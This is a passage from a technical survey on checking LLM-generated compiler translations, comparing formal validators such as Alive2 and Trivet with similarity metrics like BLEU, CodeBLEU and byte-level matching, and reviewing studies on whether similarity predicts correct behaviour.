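The brackets mean rounding down. At the start, the total is 0 + ⌊33/4⌋ = 8. After one pass, it is 1 + ⌊29/4⌋ = 8. Each pass adds 1 to the first term and takes 1 from the second, so the total never changes. When *x* is smaller than *b*, the second term is 0, so *q* is the answer. The proof also has to rule out overflow and division by zero.

Liao and colleagues tested Trivet on 74 correct and 74 incorrect transformations. It proved all the correct ones and refuted 73 of the incorrect ones. The remaining one replaced a loop that adds `x` to a total `n` times with the multiplication `x * n`. If `n` is 0 and `x` is poison, the loop never uses `x` and returns 0, but the multiplication returns poison. Trivet's model did not find this input in its five attempts.

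Alive2 proved 20 of the 30 correct transformations that had no loops and used integers of a fixed size, while Trivet proved all 30. The researchers chose half of the 30 from cases that Alive2 could not finish in ten seconds, so this isn't its usual success rate. Given two hours for each of those 15, Alive2 proved 5. It proved the other 15 in less than a second each, whereas Trivet typically took about eight minutes. Of the 30 incorrect transformations of the same kind, Alive2 refuted 29, usually in about a tenth of a second. A sensible evaluator would try Alive2 first and use something like Trivet only for the cases that remain.

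Trivet also proves rules for integers of every size at once, which Alive2 cannot do. This helps compiler writers but matters less for checking a translated function, whose types are already fixed. Trivet's restrictions matter more. It handles only integer instructions, not memory or floating-point numbers, and it requires loops to have a simple form and a loop-free replacement. It cannot handle even the unoptimised version of `add`, which stores its arguments on the stack, unless mem2reg removes the stack slots first.

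### Does GIMPLE's missing specification rule out proof?

Valenzuela Ramirez and colleagues ruled out proofs for IRIS-14B because neither GIMPLE nor LLVM IR has a complete formal definition. But Alive2's developers also lacked one for LLVM IR, so they wrote their own formal account, compared it with what the compiler did, and contributed eight corrections to LLVM's manual.

Similar work has been done on GIMPLE. Walfridsson (2022), in *Translation validation*, announced a tool that checks whether one GIMPLE function refines another by comparing return values and global memory. *Part 2* (2022), a blog post on verifying GCC's optimisations, explains how a program builds a formula for each instruction in a function. Integers are represented as fixed-length strings of bits, as in Alive2.

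The formal account of GIMPLE is still unsettled. In a later talk, *Formalizing the semantics of GIMPLE*, Walfridsson reported optimisations that break GIMPLE's rules and others that need something the rules cannot express.

A validator for IRIS-14B would have to combine the two encodings and state how the programs correspond. Both programs would start with the same arguments and memory, and the candidate's final result would have to refine the source's. Similar tools already work across two languages. Berger, Briles and colleagues check LLVM's translation of its IR into machine code for 64-bit ARM processors in *Translation Validation for LLVM's AArch64 Backend*. Kasampalis, Park and colleagues (2021) proposed a validator that takes the languages as parameters in *Language-parametric compiler validation with application to LLVM*, whereas earlier systems were custom-made.

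*ForTress* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also provides the missing definitions for one task, translating scientific programs from Fortran to Python. A language model writes the translation rules and drafts formal definitions of the relevant parts of both languages. Human experts review the definitions, and Lean checks proofs about the rules. One early rule replaced Fortran's rounding function `ANINT` with Python's `np.round`. Both round 1.5 to 2, but `ANINT` rounds 2.5 to 3, while `np.round` rounds it to 2 because it rounds halves to the nearest even number. Lean confirmed a proof that the rule was wrong, and then a proof that a repaired version was right.

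The second proof is about exact real numbers, but the Python code uses floating-point numbers, so the proof does not cover every detail of the program that runs. Dai and colleagues have checked proofs for 121 of the 188 rule audits they recorded, 41 of which depend on extra conditions.

The argument about GIMPLE is therefore right in the narrow sense that nobody can prove a translation correct against an official definition that does not exist. They can still prove it correct against a written model of GIMPLE, but the proof is only as reliable as that model. Running the program uses the real GCC instead of a model but, unlike a proof, covers only some of the inputs.

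### Comparing the candidate with Clang's output

Alive2 could already provide some of this evidence for C programs. Valenzuela Ramirez and colleagues compiled all their test programs with Clang as well as GCC, so each has a trusted version in LLVM IR. Alive2 could check whether IRIS-14B's candidate refines Clang's version, and this check would not require a formal semantics for GIMPLE.

This comparison would catch errors that their tests cannot. If the model added `nsw` to an unsigned addition, Alive2 would report an overflowing input as a counterexample. It would also accept differences in register names, instruction order or stack use, which a text comparison would penalise. ExeBench's short functions would suit it better than the contest programs, many of which have loops.

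If Clang compiled the C program correctly and the candidate refines Clang's output, then the candidate also refines the C program. But the model translated GIMPLE, not C, and GCC had already made some choices in producing the GIMPLE. For example, C allows a compiler to call either function first in `f() - g()`. If both functions print something and the two compilers choose different orders, a perfect translation of the GIMPLE will not refine Clang's version. Some reported failures would therefore need to be rechecked. The comparison could also miss a mistranslation of the GIMPLE if the result happened to match Clang's choice.

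That comparison would also be unavailable where the translator is most useful. One suggested use is compiling Modula-2, an older language that GCC supports and LLVM does not, so there is no LLVM version to compare with. Valenzuela Ramirez and colleagues also suggest that translation would let GCC projects use Alive2. Any proof would then apply to the translated code, and would hold for the original GIMPLE only if the translation was correct.

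### A model's opinion and a checked proof

It takes much less work to show both programs to a language model and ask whether they are equivalent. The answer may well be right, but it comes with nothing that another program can check. Lean checks every step of a proof, so it doesn't matter how often the model that wrote the proof makes mistakes.

Wang, Miltner and Chen (2026), in *Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs*, measured the difference by giving five models 200 pairs of equivalent programs in two small languages with unfamiliar notation. The models first gave a verdict and explained it in ordinary English. Separately, they wrote a proof in a fixed format, which a checker and an SMT solver examined. A model could leave some claims unproved for the solver to check. The table gives percentages, and the last column is the share of program statements in accepted proofs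 that the model left to the solver.

| Model | Correct verdicts | Proofs accepted at first attempt | Left to the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 100 | 94 | 16.3 |
| Opus 5.5 | 91 | 54.5 | 29.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 86.5 | 53 | 77.4 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 78.5 | 40.5 | 93.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97 | 40 | 94.1 |

Overall, 90.6% of the verdicts were correct, but the checker accepted only 56.4% of the proofs. The first figure overstates the models' ability to judge equivalence because every pair was equivalent, so a program that always answered "equivalent" would have scored 100%. The second figure depends partly on formatting. Opus 5.5's first answer was malformed in 58 of the 200 tasks, and these errors are weak evidence about its reasoning.

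An explanation can also be wrong when the verdict is right. In one pair of programs that draw a row of pixels, the original resets the variables `x` and `y` at the end of each pixel, while the optimised version resets them at the start of the next. Opus 5.5 correctly called the programs equivalent, but wrote that `x` and `y` always have the same values in both programs at the start of the outer loop. In one run, `x` was 0 in the original at that point and 5 in the optimised version. The formal checker would reject this claim. When it had to write a formal proof, Opus 5.5 eventually gave a correct condition that treats the first pixel, the gaps between pixels and the end of the row separately.

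Models are less reliable when the claim they are judging is false. Wang and colleagues asked each model to judge individual claims from its own proofs. The models agreed with the solver on 98.8% of the claims, but accepted 27 of the 411 that the solver had refuted. Judging whole programs can be harder. In Dristi and Dwyer's experiment, models that only read the code missed more of the non-equivalent programs than testing did. Older models had trouble even following the IR. In *Can Large Language Models Understand Intermediate Representations?*, Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 reconstructed the full set of branches and loops for only 39 of 164 programs.

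The accepted proofs are also limited, because the solver, like Alive2, checks loops only to a fixed depth. A proof that relies on the solver for a loop therefore holds only to that depth. GPT-6-Luna and Qwen3.8-27B relied on the solver for most of their loops. GPT-6.1-Sol usually supplied its own loop invariant, although the solver still checked parts of the argument.

Feedback from the checker helped every model. When the models were shown which steps had failed and could revise their proofs, the share accepted rose from 56.4% to 79.7%. Opus 5.5 improved most, from 54.5% to 97.5%.

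## How is similarity to a reference output computed?

Researchers can compare a candidate with a reference output for almost any pair of texts, because the comparison doesn't require code that runs, as a test does, or an exact account of what the code means, as a proof does. In *SoK*, Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026) counted 53 different measures in 22 papers on decompiling with language models, and many of them score resemblance to the original program.

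Take this LLVM IR function, which returns *a* − *b*, as the reference output:

```llvm
define i32 @diff(i32 %a, i32 %b) {
  %r = sub nsw i32 %a, %b
  ret i32 %r
}
```

Here are three candidates. The first only renames the registers, the second swaps the operands, and the third ignores its inputs:

```llvm
define i32 @diff(i32 %0, i32 %1) {     ; renamed
  %3 = sub nsw i32 %0, %1
  ret i32 %3
}

define i32 @diff(i32 %a, i32 %b) {     ; swapped
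  %r = sub nsw i32 %b, %a
  ret i32 %r
}

define i32 @diff(i32 %a, i32 %b) {     ; constant
  ret i32 0
}
```

For the inputs 5 and 3, the reference and the renamed candidate return 2. The swapped candidate returns −2 and the constant one returns 0.

### Exact match and edit distance

A candidate is an *exact match* if it is identical to the reference, character for character. None of the three candidates is an exact match. If the reference is correct, an exact match is correct too, but a mismatch is very weak evidence of an error, because one extra space is enough to cause a mismatch.

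*Edit distance* is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. Researchers usually divide it by the length of the longer text, and some subtract the result from 1 to get a similarity. Without comments, the reference has 75 characters. The renamed candidate differs in six of them, for a similarity of 0.92, and the swapped candidate differs in two, for a similarity of 0.97.

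The same thing happens in ordinary programming languages. Dristi and Dwyer (2025), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Surface Bias in Code Evaluation Metrics*, measure similarity by averaging edit similarity and a comparison of syntax trees. In one of their examples, changing `!=` to `==` in a Python function that checks for palindromes breaks the function but leaves the similarity at 0.99, while a correct one-line version scores 0.48.

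### BLEU

BLEU dates from 2002, when researchers introduced it to score machine translation between human languages. It counts *n-grams*, which are runs of *n* consecutive tokens. For each length from 1 to 4, the precision *pₙ* is the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. An n-gram earns credit only as many times as the reference contains it, a rule called clipping. The score is:

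BLEU = BP × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

BP is the brevity penalty, which stops a model from scoring well with a very short output. If the candidate has *c* tokens and the reference has *r*, BP is 1 when *c* is at least *r*, and e^(1 − *r*/*c*) otherwise.

If each name, keyword and punctuation mark is one token, the reference has 23 tokens. The pair `i32 %b` occurs twice in the swapped candidate but only once in the reference, so it counts once.

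| Candidate | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₃ | *p*₄ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed (correct) | 17/23 | 10/22 | 5/21 | 3/20 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Swapped (wrong) | 23/23 | 18/22 | 16/21 | 14/20 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Constant (wrong) | 14/15 | 11/14 | 9/13 | 8/12 | 0.59 | 0.45 |

The swapped candidate keeps every token of the reference, so its unigram precision *p*₁ is 1. The renamed candidate is the only correct one, but it scores lowest, below even the function that always returns 0, which incurs the brevity penalty.

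BLEU also depends on how the evaluator splits the text into tokens. If `%a` counts as two tokens, `%` and `a`, the renamed candidate's unigram precision rises from 0.74 to 0.79. Short functions are a problem because a candidate that shares no run of four tokens with the reference has *p*₄ = 0 and therefore a BLEU of 0, unless the software adjusts for this. A BLEU score is hard to interpret if a paper doesn't name the software and the tokeniser.

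BLEU allows several references per sentence because a sentence has many good translations. Evaluations of code usually have only one. For LLVM IR, an evaluator could easily make more by compiling the same program at several optimisation levels. This would at least stop BLEU from penalising a candidate for resembling the two-instruction version of `add` instead of the eight-instruction one.

### CrystalBLEU

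Unrelated programs in the same language share many n-grams because the language requires them. Eghbali and Pradel (2022), in *CrystalBLEU*, argue that these shared n-grams make it harder for BLEU to distinguish similar code from code that is merely in the same language. CrystalBLEU therefore removes the most common n-grams, typically the top 500, before calculating the score.

This makes sense for IR, where so much of the text is fixed, but it doesn't help with renaming. If the list of common tokens covers the punctuation and the words `define`, `i32` and `ret`, nine of the reference's 23 tokens remain, and six of those are register names. The renamed candidate's unigram precision falls from 0.74 to 3/9, or 0.33, while the swapped candidate's stays at 1.

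### CodeBLEU

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, add three measures designed for code to ordinary BLEU:

CodeBLEU = *α* × BLEU + *β* × weighted BLEU + *γ* × syntax match + *δ* × data-flow match

- **Weighted BLEU** uses single tokens only and gives the language's keywords five times the weight of other tokens.
- **Syntax match** parses both programs into syntax trees, which show how the parts of a program nest. It is the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the candidate. The leaves, which hold the names, don't count.
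- **Data-flow match** draws a graph of which variables each value comes from, replaces the names with standard ones, and gives the share of the reference's links that the candidate also has.

CodeBLEU's four weights add up to 1. The simplest choice is 0.25 each, but Ren and colleagues recommend 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, which puts most of the weight on syntax and data flow. Dristi and Dwyer found 93 papers from 2021 to 2025 that used CodeBLEU in an evaluation, more than for any of the other three code measures they examined.

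The data-flow match can detect errors that the other parts miss. Ren and colleagues give the example of a function that should return the mean of an array. Changing `return y` to `return x` leaves BLEU at 95.47 out of 100 and the syntax match at 100, but the data-flow match falls because the returned value comes from a different variable.

The data-flow comparison does not catch the swapped subtraction. The links show which variables a result comes from, but not which side of the minus sign each one is on, so *a* − *b* and *b* − *a* have the same links. If we calculate CodeBLEU by hand for the IR, treating `define`, `i32`, `sub`, `nsw` and `ret` as keywords, both candidates get full marks for syntax and data flow. The renamed candidate scores 0.81 and the swapped one 0.95 with equal weights, or 0.92 and 0.98 with the recommended weights. CodeBLEU narrows the gap between the candidates but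 still gives the wrong one the higher score.

We have to do this by hand because the software released with CodeBLEU does not support LLVM IR. For each language, it needs a grammar for the parser library tree-sitter, a list of keywords, and rules for extracting data flow. The release covers languages such as Java, C# and Python. A tree-sitter grammar for LLVM IR already exists, so someone could add the keywords and data-flow rules. Running the software on IR with another language's setting would be a mistake that is easy to overlook, because tree-sitter produces a tree even for text it cannot parse properly. The program could then print a score that has little to do with the structure of the code.

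BLEU and CodeBLEU scores need to be treated with care. In Ren and colleagues' example of renaming, two programs differ only in the name of a local variable. The figure's caption gives the pair a BLEU of 68.14 and a CodeBLEU of 83.97, but the text gives 75.71 and 88.04.

### Trees and graphs

Other measures compare only structure. *Tree edit distance* counts the nodes that must be added, removed or relabelled to turn one syntax tree into the other. Song, Lothritz and colleagues applied it to several programming languages in *Revisiting Code Similarity Evaluation with Abstract Syntax Tree Edit Distance* and found that it correlates highly with established similarity measures.

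*Benchmarks and Metrics for Evaluations of Code Generation* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2024) describes RUBY, a metric that compares graphs of the dependencies between statements. If RUBY can't build these graphs, it compares syntax trees, and if that fails too, it compares the text by edit distance. Two candidates for the same source program can therefore get scores from different methods.

A *control-flow graph* has a node for each basic block and an edge for each possible jump between blocks. Yoda, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Executability and Program Equivalence in Decompilation*, compare two such graphs by their size. They count the nodes *N*, the edges *E* and the cyclomatic complexity *C* = *E* − *N* + 2, which measures how many independent paths the function has. For each count, the similarity of the values *x* and *y* is:

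*s*(*x*, *y*) = 1 − |*x* − *y*| / max(*x*, *y*)

If both values are 0, the similarity is 1. The final score is the average over the three counts. The third count adds little because it follows from the other two.

All three versions of `diff` have one block and no jumps, so they all score 1, including the one that returns 0. SK2Decompile's wrong version of `decode6` also scores 1, because it has a single `if` in the same place as the original. Correct code can score badly, because a compiler can replace a short `if` with LLVM's `select` instruction without changing the behaviour. This turns three blocks and three edges into one block with no edges, so the similarity is (1/3 + 0 + 1/2)/3, or 0.28.

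### Scores from trained models

*CodeBERTScore* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to turn each token in the candidate and the reference into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects the token and its context. It leaves out most punctuation and matches each remaining token with the most similar one in the other program. Precision *P* is the average similarity over the candidate's tokens, and recall *R* is the average over the reference's. The final score is either 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) or 10*PR*/(9*P* + *R*), and the second formula gives more weight to recall.

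CodeBERTScore doesn't require an exact match, so a renamed variable can still score well. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, the reference finds the position of an item in a list. BLEU and CrystalBLEU give a higher score to a function that only reports whether the item is present, while CodeBERTScore favours one that finds the position with a different kind of loop. Zhou and colleagues trained models for Java, Python, C, C++ and JavaScript. Someone who wanted to score LLVM IR would have to train another model or rely on one that was trained on little IR.

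Dong, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *CodeScore*, train a model to predict test results without running the code. They had language models write more than 20 programs per task on average, ran each program on an average of more than 100 tests, and recorded the share it passed. CodeScore's training minimises this quantity:

(predicted share − actual share)² − log *p*

Here *p* is the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer about whether the program runs without errors. The model can evaluate a program against a reference, a written description, or both.

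Dong and colleagues illustrate the need for such a score with two versions of bubble sort. One doesn't run because it uses `=` where it should use `>`, yet its BLEU is 0.961 and its CodeBLEU is 0.884. The other sorts correctly but uses different names and an early exit, and it scores only 0.204 and 0.265. CodeScore is designed to measure the right thing, but it is a prediction, so it can be wrong about any particular program. It also predicts the share of tests a program passes, not whether the program passes all of them.

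### Putting IR into a standard form

Text comparisons are less reliable for IR than for source code, for three reasons. The first is that register names are arbitrary, and compilers often number them. Removing one instruction near the top of a numbered function renumbers every later result, which changes the text of nearly every line after it.

Many instructions can also go in either order. The unoptimised version of `add`, for example, can store either argument first without changing the result.

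Finally, IR is repetitive. Clang emits almost the same stack instructions for any unoptimised function that combines two integers, so a candidate can score highly without the correct instruction for combining them.

An evaluator can remove some of these differences by first putting both texts into a standard form. The simplest method renames the registers in order of appearance, starting with the parameters. The renamed version of `diff` then becomes identical to the reference, with a BLEU of 1, while the swapped version stays at 0.81. LLVM's `normalize` pass renames and reorders instructions to make two files easier to compare.

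Simple renaming fails when the candidate's instructions are in a different order from the reference's. If a correct candidate for `add` loads `b` before `a`, the register that held `a` in the reference holds `b` in the candidate, and the addition's operands are `%1, %0` instead of `%0, %1`. Renaming also has to leave function names unchanged, because other code uses them, and it works only if the candidate parses.

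Running the same optimiser on both texts removes more differences. It can reduce both the long and the short version of `add` to the same two instructions, and it turns a multiplication by 8 into a shift. But no standard form can be identical for every pair of equivalent programs, because comparing the forms would then decide whether any two programs are equivalent, which no algorithm can do.

### Comparing after a round trip

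A *round trip* translates the candidate back into the source program's form and compares the result with the source program, so it needs no separate reference output.

Cummins and colleagues used this method for a version of LLM Compiler that they trained to turn assembly into LLVM IR. LLVM compiled the model's IR back to assembly, and the researchers compared the text of that assembly with the original. They took 2,015 pieces of assembly from MiBench, a set of benchmark programs for embedded processors.

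| Model | Compiled back to assembly | BLEU with the original | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Compiler, 13 billion parameters | 905 | 0.960 | 13.8% |
| LLM Compiler, 7 billion parameters | 936 | 0.951 | 12.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 127 | 0.429 | 0% |

Cummins and colleagues treat an exact match as proof that the IR is correct, so the match rate is a lower bound on correctness. However, it is unclear which total they used to calculate the 13.8% match rate. In the table's caption, they describe it as a share of the code that made it back to assembly, which would mean about 125 matches. In the introduction, they write that the model's disassembly is correct 14% of the time, which would mean about 278.

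The BLEU of 0.960 greatly overstates the model's performance because it excludes the 1,110 programs that did not complete the round trip. In a separate test of the 7-billion-parameter model, Cummins and colleagues removed stages of its training one at a time. As the share of programs that completed the round trip fell from 49.4% to 39.0%, BLEU rose from 0.951 to 0.965. A likely reason is that the weaker models succeeded mostly on easier programs.

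Even an exact match can miss a wrongly added `nsw`, which leaves the assembly unchanged but can make the IR fail after further optimisation.

### Comparing machine code byte by byte

Recent work on decompilation makes the same comparison on machine code. The decompiler produces C, a compiler turns the C back into machine code, and the evaluator compares the bytes with those of the original. Shypula and colleagues note that people who reconstruct the lost source code of classic video games have long worked towards this kind of match.

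The method also works for IR if the evaluator compiles the candidate and the reference with the same settings. With optimisation on, LLVM turns `diff` into five bytes for a 64-bit Linux machine:

| Version | Machine code |
|---|---|
| Reference | `89 f8 29 f0 c3` |
| Renamed | `89 f8 29 f0 c3` |
| Swapped | `89 f0 29 f8 c3` |

Register names in the IR have no effect on the machine code, so the correct candidate matches exactly and the wrong one doesn't.

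A match is strong evidence because a processor that runs the same bytes on the same data does the same thing. A mismatch is weak evidence because a compiler can choose different instructions for C code that behaves identically. Shypula and colleagues' results on ExeBench functions with their names removed show how often this happens:

| Decompiler | Optimisation | Passed the tests | Matched byte for byte |
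|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra with added declarations | off | 83.1% | 17.2% |
| Ghidra with added declarations | `-O2` | 80.3% | 40.8% |
| Decaf, one attempt | `-O2` | 59.1% | 38.0% |
| Decaf, best of 32 | `-O2` | 83.9% | 70.9% |

With optimisation off, most of the Ghidra code that passes the tests fails to match. The compiler then translates the C closely, so an extra variable or a different kind of loop changes the compiled bytes. At `-O2`, the optimiser removes many of these differences, and Ghidra's match rate more than doubles, although its code passes slightly fewer tests.

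The evaluator should also use the same compiler for the candidate and the reference. When Shypula and colleagues used Clang to recompile code for functions originally compiled with GCC, they found no byte-for-byte matches, although about 70% of the selected candidates passed the tests. For the same reason, an evaluator of GIMPLE-to-LLVM translation should compare the candidate with Clang's LLVM IR, compiled in the same way, not with GCC's machine code.

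Matching can miss a call to the wrong function or the use of a wrong constant. Machine code contains addresses that the linker fills in later, such as the location of a called function or a stored constant. Shypula and colleagues let these bytes match anything, because correct code would otherwise fail. But a candidate that calls `fmin` instead of `fmax`, or multiplies by the wrong stored constant, may differ from the original only in those bytes. An evaluator can catch these errors by also checking which function or constant each address refers to.

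Partial byte similarity is much weaker evidence than a full match. Shypula and colleagues show a correct and an incorrect candidate for the function that splits a number into two close factors, both with the same byte distance from the original.

### Where similarity is useful

Edit distance from the original source is one way to measure whether decompiled code looks like something a person would write, which tests cannot measure. For unoptimised functions with their names removed, Ghidra's output had a normalised edit distance of 69.5%, compared with 56.0% for Decaf's model, which passed fewer tests on a single attempt. An analyst who has to read the code may reasonably care about both edit distance and test results.

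Output that is close to the original may still be hard to read, because the original may be too. Kohli and colleagues therefore also use R2I, a readability index that combines 31 features of the code, to compare each system's output with the conventional decompiler's. Agent4Decompile, the system that passed the most tests, improved the index by 0.05, while FidelityGPT improved it by 0.42. Readability matters much less for LLVM IR, which usually goes straight to a compiler.

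Similarity can also help when nobody can run the code, for example because it needs missing libraries or unusual hardware, or may be malicious. If a trusted reference exists, the evaluator can compile both versions with the same settings, accept exact matches after checking the addresses, and then examine the rest. The rest will include many correct candidates, so a low score should prompt a closer look rather than rejection. Candidates that score high without matching exactly also need checking, because they can still be wrong, as the swapped subtraction shows.

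## Does similarity to a reference predict correct behaviour?

The swapped subtraction scores well on every text measure and still gives wrong answers, but one invented example can't show how often this happens with real model output. To find out, researchers score the same candidates for similarity and for behaviour, then check how well the two scores agree. Their results range from a moderate relationship to none, and much of the difference comes from which candidates they compare.

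### Sixty-four C functions

Armengol-Estapé and O'Boyle (2021), in *Learning C to x86 Translation*, trained several small models to compile C to x86 assembly and tested each one on 64 short functions. They recorded whether GCC could assemble the output, its BLEU score (out of 100) against GCC's unoptimised assembly, and whether the two versions gave the same results on random inputs. Each model generated five candidates per function, and the researchers kept the best.

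The best model produced valid assembly for 37 functions and correct assembly for 21. Here are six of the 64:

| Function | BLEU | Assembled | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sum_of_squares` | 98.3 | yes | yes |
| `dot` | 97.5 | yes | no |
| `clamp` | 96.8 | yes | no |
| `sum_n` | 96.7 | yes | yes |
| `min_elt` | 88.0 | no | no |
| `digits` | 82.3 | yes | yes |

The candidates for `dot` and `clamp` are almost copies of GCC's code and fail, while the one for `digits` differs more and passes.

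An error can involve very little text. In one candidate for `search`, a function that finds a number's position in an array, the model left out the instructions that multiply the index by four and load the array element from memory, so the loop compares the number with part of a memory address. The candidate passed five of nine tests, probably those in which the number was not in the array.

BLEU still helped predict correctness for these functions. Of the 20 that scored above 95, 17 were correct, compared with 4 of the other 44. The correlation between BLEU and correctness was 0.54. A correlation of 0 would mean that correct and incorrect candidates had the same average score, and 1 would mean that all correct candidates had the same score and all incorrect ones had the same lower score.

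Simpler measures predicted correctness at least as well. Correctness had a correlation of 0.60 with whether the output assembled and −0.61 with the number of parameters in the C function. An evaluator could therefore have predicted correctness about as well by counting parameters, without looking at the model's output. Armengol-Estapé and O'Boyle concluded that BLEU is not reliable enough to replace tests.

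The conditions of this experiment also favoured BLEU. With optimisation off, GCC translates each C statement in a fixed way, and the models were trained on GCC's output, so a correct translation was likely to differ little from GCC's. One correct candidate differed only in omitting `endbr64`, a security instruction that many processors ignore.

BLEU can be high even when a model translates nothing, as the smallest model's results show. On a separate set of 1,000 functions from GitHub, 98.5% of its output was valid assembly, but Armengol-Estapé and O'Boyle found that this output was unrelated to the C code and that the model repeated itself for different inputs. Its BLEU on that set was 47.5 because all assembly from the same compiler is so similar. On the 64 test functions, its BLEU was 32.7, but none of its output assembled, so none passed a test. A BLEU of 40 or 50 on assembly is therefore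 not evidence that a model has translated even part of the code.

### Random programs with checksums

Näumann and colleagues ran a larger test with 1,024 random C programs they generated with Csmith. Each program's checksum combines intermediate values from the whole run, so a mistake almost anywhere in a translation is likely to change the checksum.

The researchers compiled each program at `-O0` (optimisation off) and `-O3`, and used the 13-billion-parameter LLM Compiler to translate the x86 code into LLVM IR. They compiled the IR back to machine code, ran it and compared the checksums. They also measured how closely the new assembly resembled the original. The translation was correct for 33% of programs at `-O0` and 63% at `-O3`.

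The next table gives the average similarity for candidates that passed and for those that failed. BLEU-1 counts only single tokens, and BLEU-4 is the usual version.

| Level | Measure | Passed | Failed | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `-O0` | BLEU-1 | 0.81 | 0.84 | −0.13 |
| `-O0` | BLEU-4 | 0.77 | 0.77 | −0.03 |
| `-O0` | CodeBLEU | 0.84 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| `-O3` | BLEU-1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
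| `-O3` | BLEU-4 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| `-O3` | CodeBLEU | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

At `-O0`, similarity did not predict correctness, and wrong translations scored slightly higher than correct ones on BLEU-1. The highest correlation, 0.35 for CodeBLEU at `-O3`, corresponds to about 12% of the variation in correctness. That result calls for some caution because CodeBLEU's released software does not support assembly and the paper does not explain the adaptation.

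Program length probably accounts for part of this. In a program of 1,000 tokens, one wrong token stops at most one single token, two pairs, three triples and four runs of four from matching the reference. BLEU falls from 1 to about 0.9975, although the checksum may be completely different. Using another register throughout the program changes far more of the text but doesn't affect behaviour. In a long program, harmless differences can therefore easily lower BLEU more than a real error does.

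The study covers one model, run once, on programs unlike those people write. Näumann and colleagues acknowledge that Csmith's programs may differ from the code LLM Compiler was trained on. This difference could lower the model's score, but it doesn't explain why correct and incorrect translations resemble the originals equally closely.

### What happens when failures are left out

The correlations cover only candidates that compiled, because the others produced no assembly to compare. At `-O0`, this excludes almost half of the candidates. This is hard to see in the paper's appendix, because two rows of its results table swap the figures for `-O0` and `-O3`. The totals add up only if 458 candidates failed to compile and 202 gave a wrong checksum at `-O0`, compared with 105 and 264 at `-O3`.

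Leaving out compile failures can lower the correlation between similarity and correctness, because these failures are often the candidates that look least like the reference. Across the 64 functions from Armengol-Estapé and O'Boyle, the average BLEU was 62.6 for output that did not assemble, 81.3 for output that assembled but was wrong, and 95.6 for correct output. If we recalculate the correlation for only the 37 functions that assembled, it falls from 0.54 to 0.43.

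The recalculated correlation is based on only a few dozen functions, so one unusual output can change it a lot. Excluding one wrong candidate, which assembled but had a BLEU of 0, raises it to 0.63.

If nobody has compiled the candidates, the correlation across all of them is the more useful figure, because it reflects how well similarity identifies code that doesn't compile. But compiling takes little time and identifies that code with certainty. An evaluator who has done it needs to separate correct code from wrong code that compiles, and the lower correlation measures how well BLEU does that.

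### Correct code that looks different

Heakl, Hashmi and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteed Guess*, trained models to translate x86 assembly into assembly for ARM and RISC-V processors. They compared some of the output with a compiler's version and counted the single-character edits between them. These examples are for 32-bit ARM:

| Edit distance | Difference from the compiler's version | Behaviour |
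|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shifts a number right by one bit instead of two | wrong |
| 4 | Keeps a variable in a different stack slot | same |
| 12 | Overwrites a value before using it | wrong |
| 12 | Swaps the stack slots of two variables | same |
| 19 | Reads a value from a different address than it was stored at | wrong |
| 50 | Loads a constant from memory instead of computing it | same |
| 78 | Replaces a multiplication with a shift and an addition | same |

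The candidate with a one-character error divides by 2 instead of 4, while the candidate with 78 edits is correct. Two candidates have the same edit distance of 12, but only one is correct, so no edit-distance cut-off could classify all seven candidates correctly.

Heakl and colleagues also count a candidate as equivalent when it reserves 800 bytes of memory instead of 400. The candidate gives the right answers, but its larger buffer could hide an overflow, as happens in some decompiled code.

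The paper's main results are both test pass rates. For 64-bit ARM with optimisation off, the best model scored 99.39% on HumanEval's short programs and 49.23% on BringupBench, a set of 65 longer ones. The preprint calls the second figure "exact match accuracy", but this means that the program's printed output matched, not its assembly. The gap between the figures comes from the difficulty of the programs, not from a difference between testing and text matching.

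Fang and Mukhanov (2024), in *Towards LLM-based optimization compilers*, do report both kinds of measure for one model on the same code. They trained Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, to apply one of LLVM's optimisation steps to basic blocks of ARM assembly. On 5,000 blocks that they had kept out of training, the results were:

| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| BLEU against LLVM's version | 0.92 |
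| Compiled | 0.66 |
| I/O accuracy | 0.54 |
| Exact match with LLVM's version | 0.50 |

The model had a high BLEU score even though its output was wrong for nearly half of the blocks. Its exact-match rate was close to its I/O accuracy, so nearly all the correct blocks were identical to LLVM's.

Fang and Mukhanov also tested the model on another 24,000 blocks of unfamiliar code from programming contests and public repositories. Exact match fell by between a fifth and almost half, to between 0.27 and 0.39 depending on the source, while I/O accuracy fell only slightly. The model still got about as many blocks right, but its output matched LLVM's text less often. Exact match alone would therefore have overstated how much ability the model lost.

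### Pairs chosen to mislead

Ordinary test sets contain few pairs of programs that look alike and behave differently, or the reverse. Dristi and Dwyer built a benchmark of such pairs, called LoCaL ("Looks Can Lie"), to find out how similarity measures cope. It has 3,117 pairs of Python programs of two kinds:

- **Small changes.** A tool makes one small edit to a working program, such as deleting an arithmetic operator. There are 2,652 of these pairs. On average, their text and structure are 92% similar, but they give the same output on only 9% of inputs.
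- **Rewrites.** These are faster versions of a program, most of them by GPT-4. There are 465 pairs. They are 64% similar on average and agree on 98.5% of inputs.

The label for each pair is the share of inputs on which both programs give the same output. GPT-4 drafted rules for sensible inputs to each problem, such as "the list must be sorted", and the researchers checked the rules by hand. A fuzzer then produced 1,000 or 2,000 inputs, and the researchers averaged the result over five runs.

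These labels give credit for partial agreement, so even the palindrome checker with `==` in place of `!=` should score above 0. Dristi and Dwyer's figure lists its functional similarity as 0.00, which can't be literally true, because both versions return false for "abc". The program is still wrong, despite looking 99% like the correct version.

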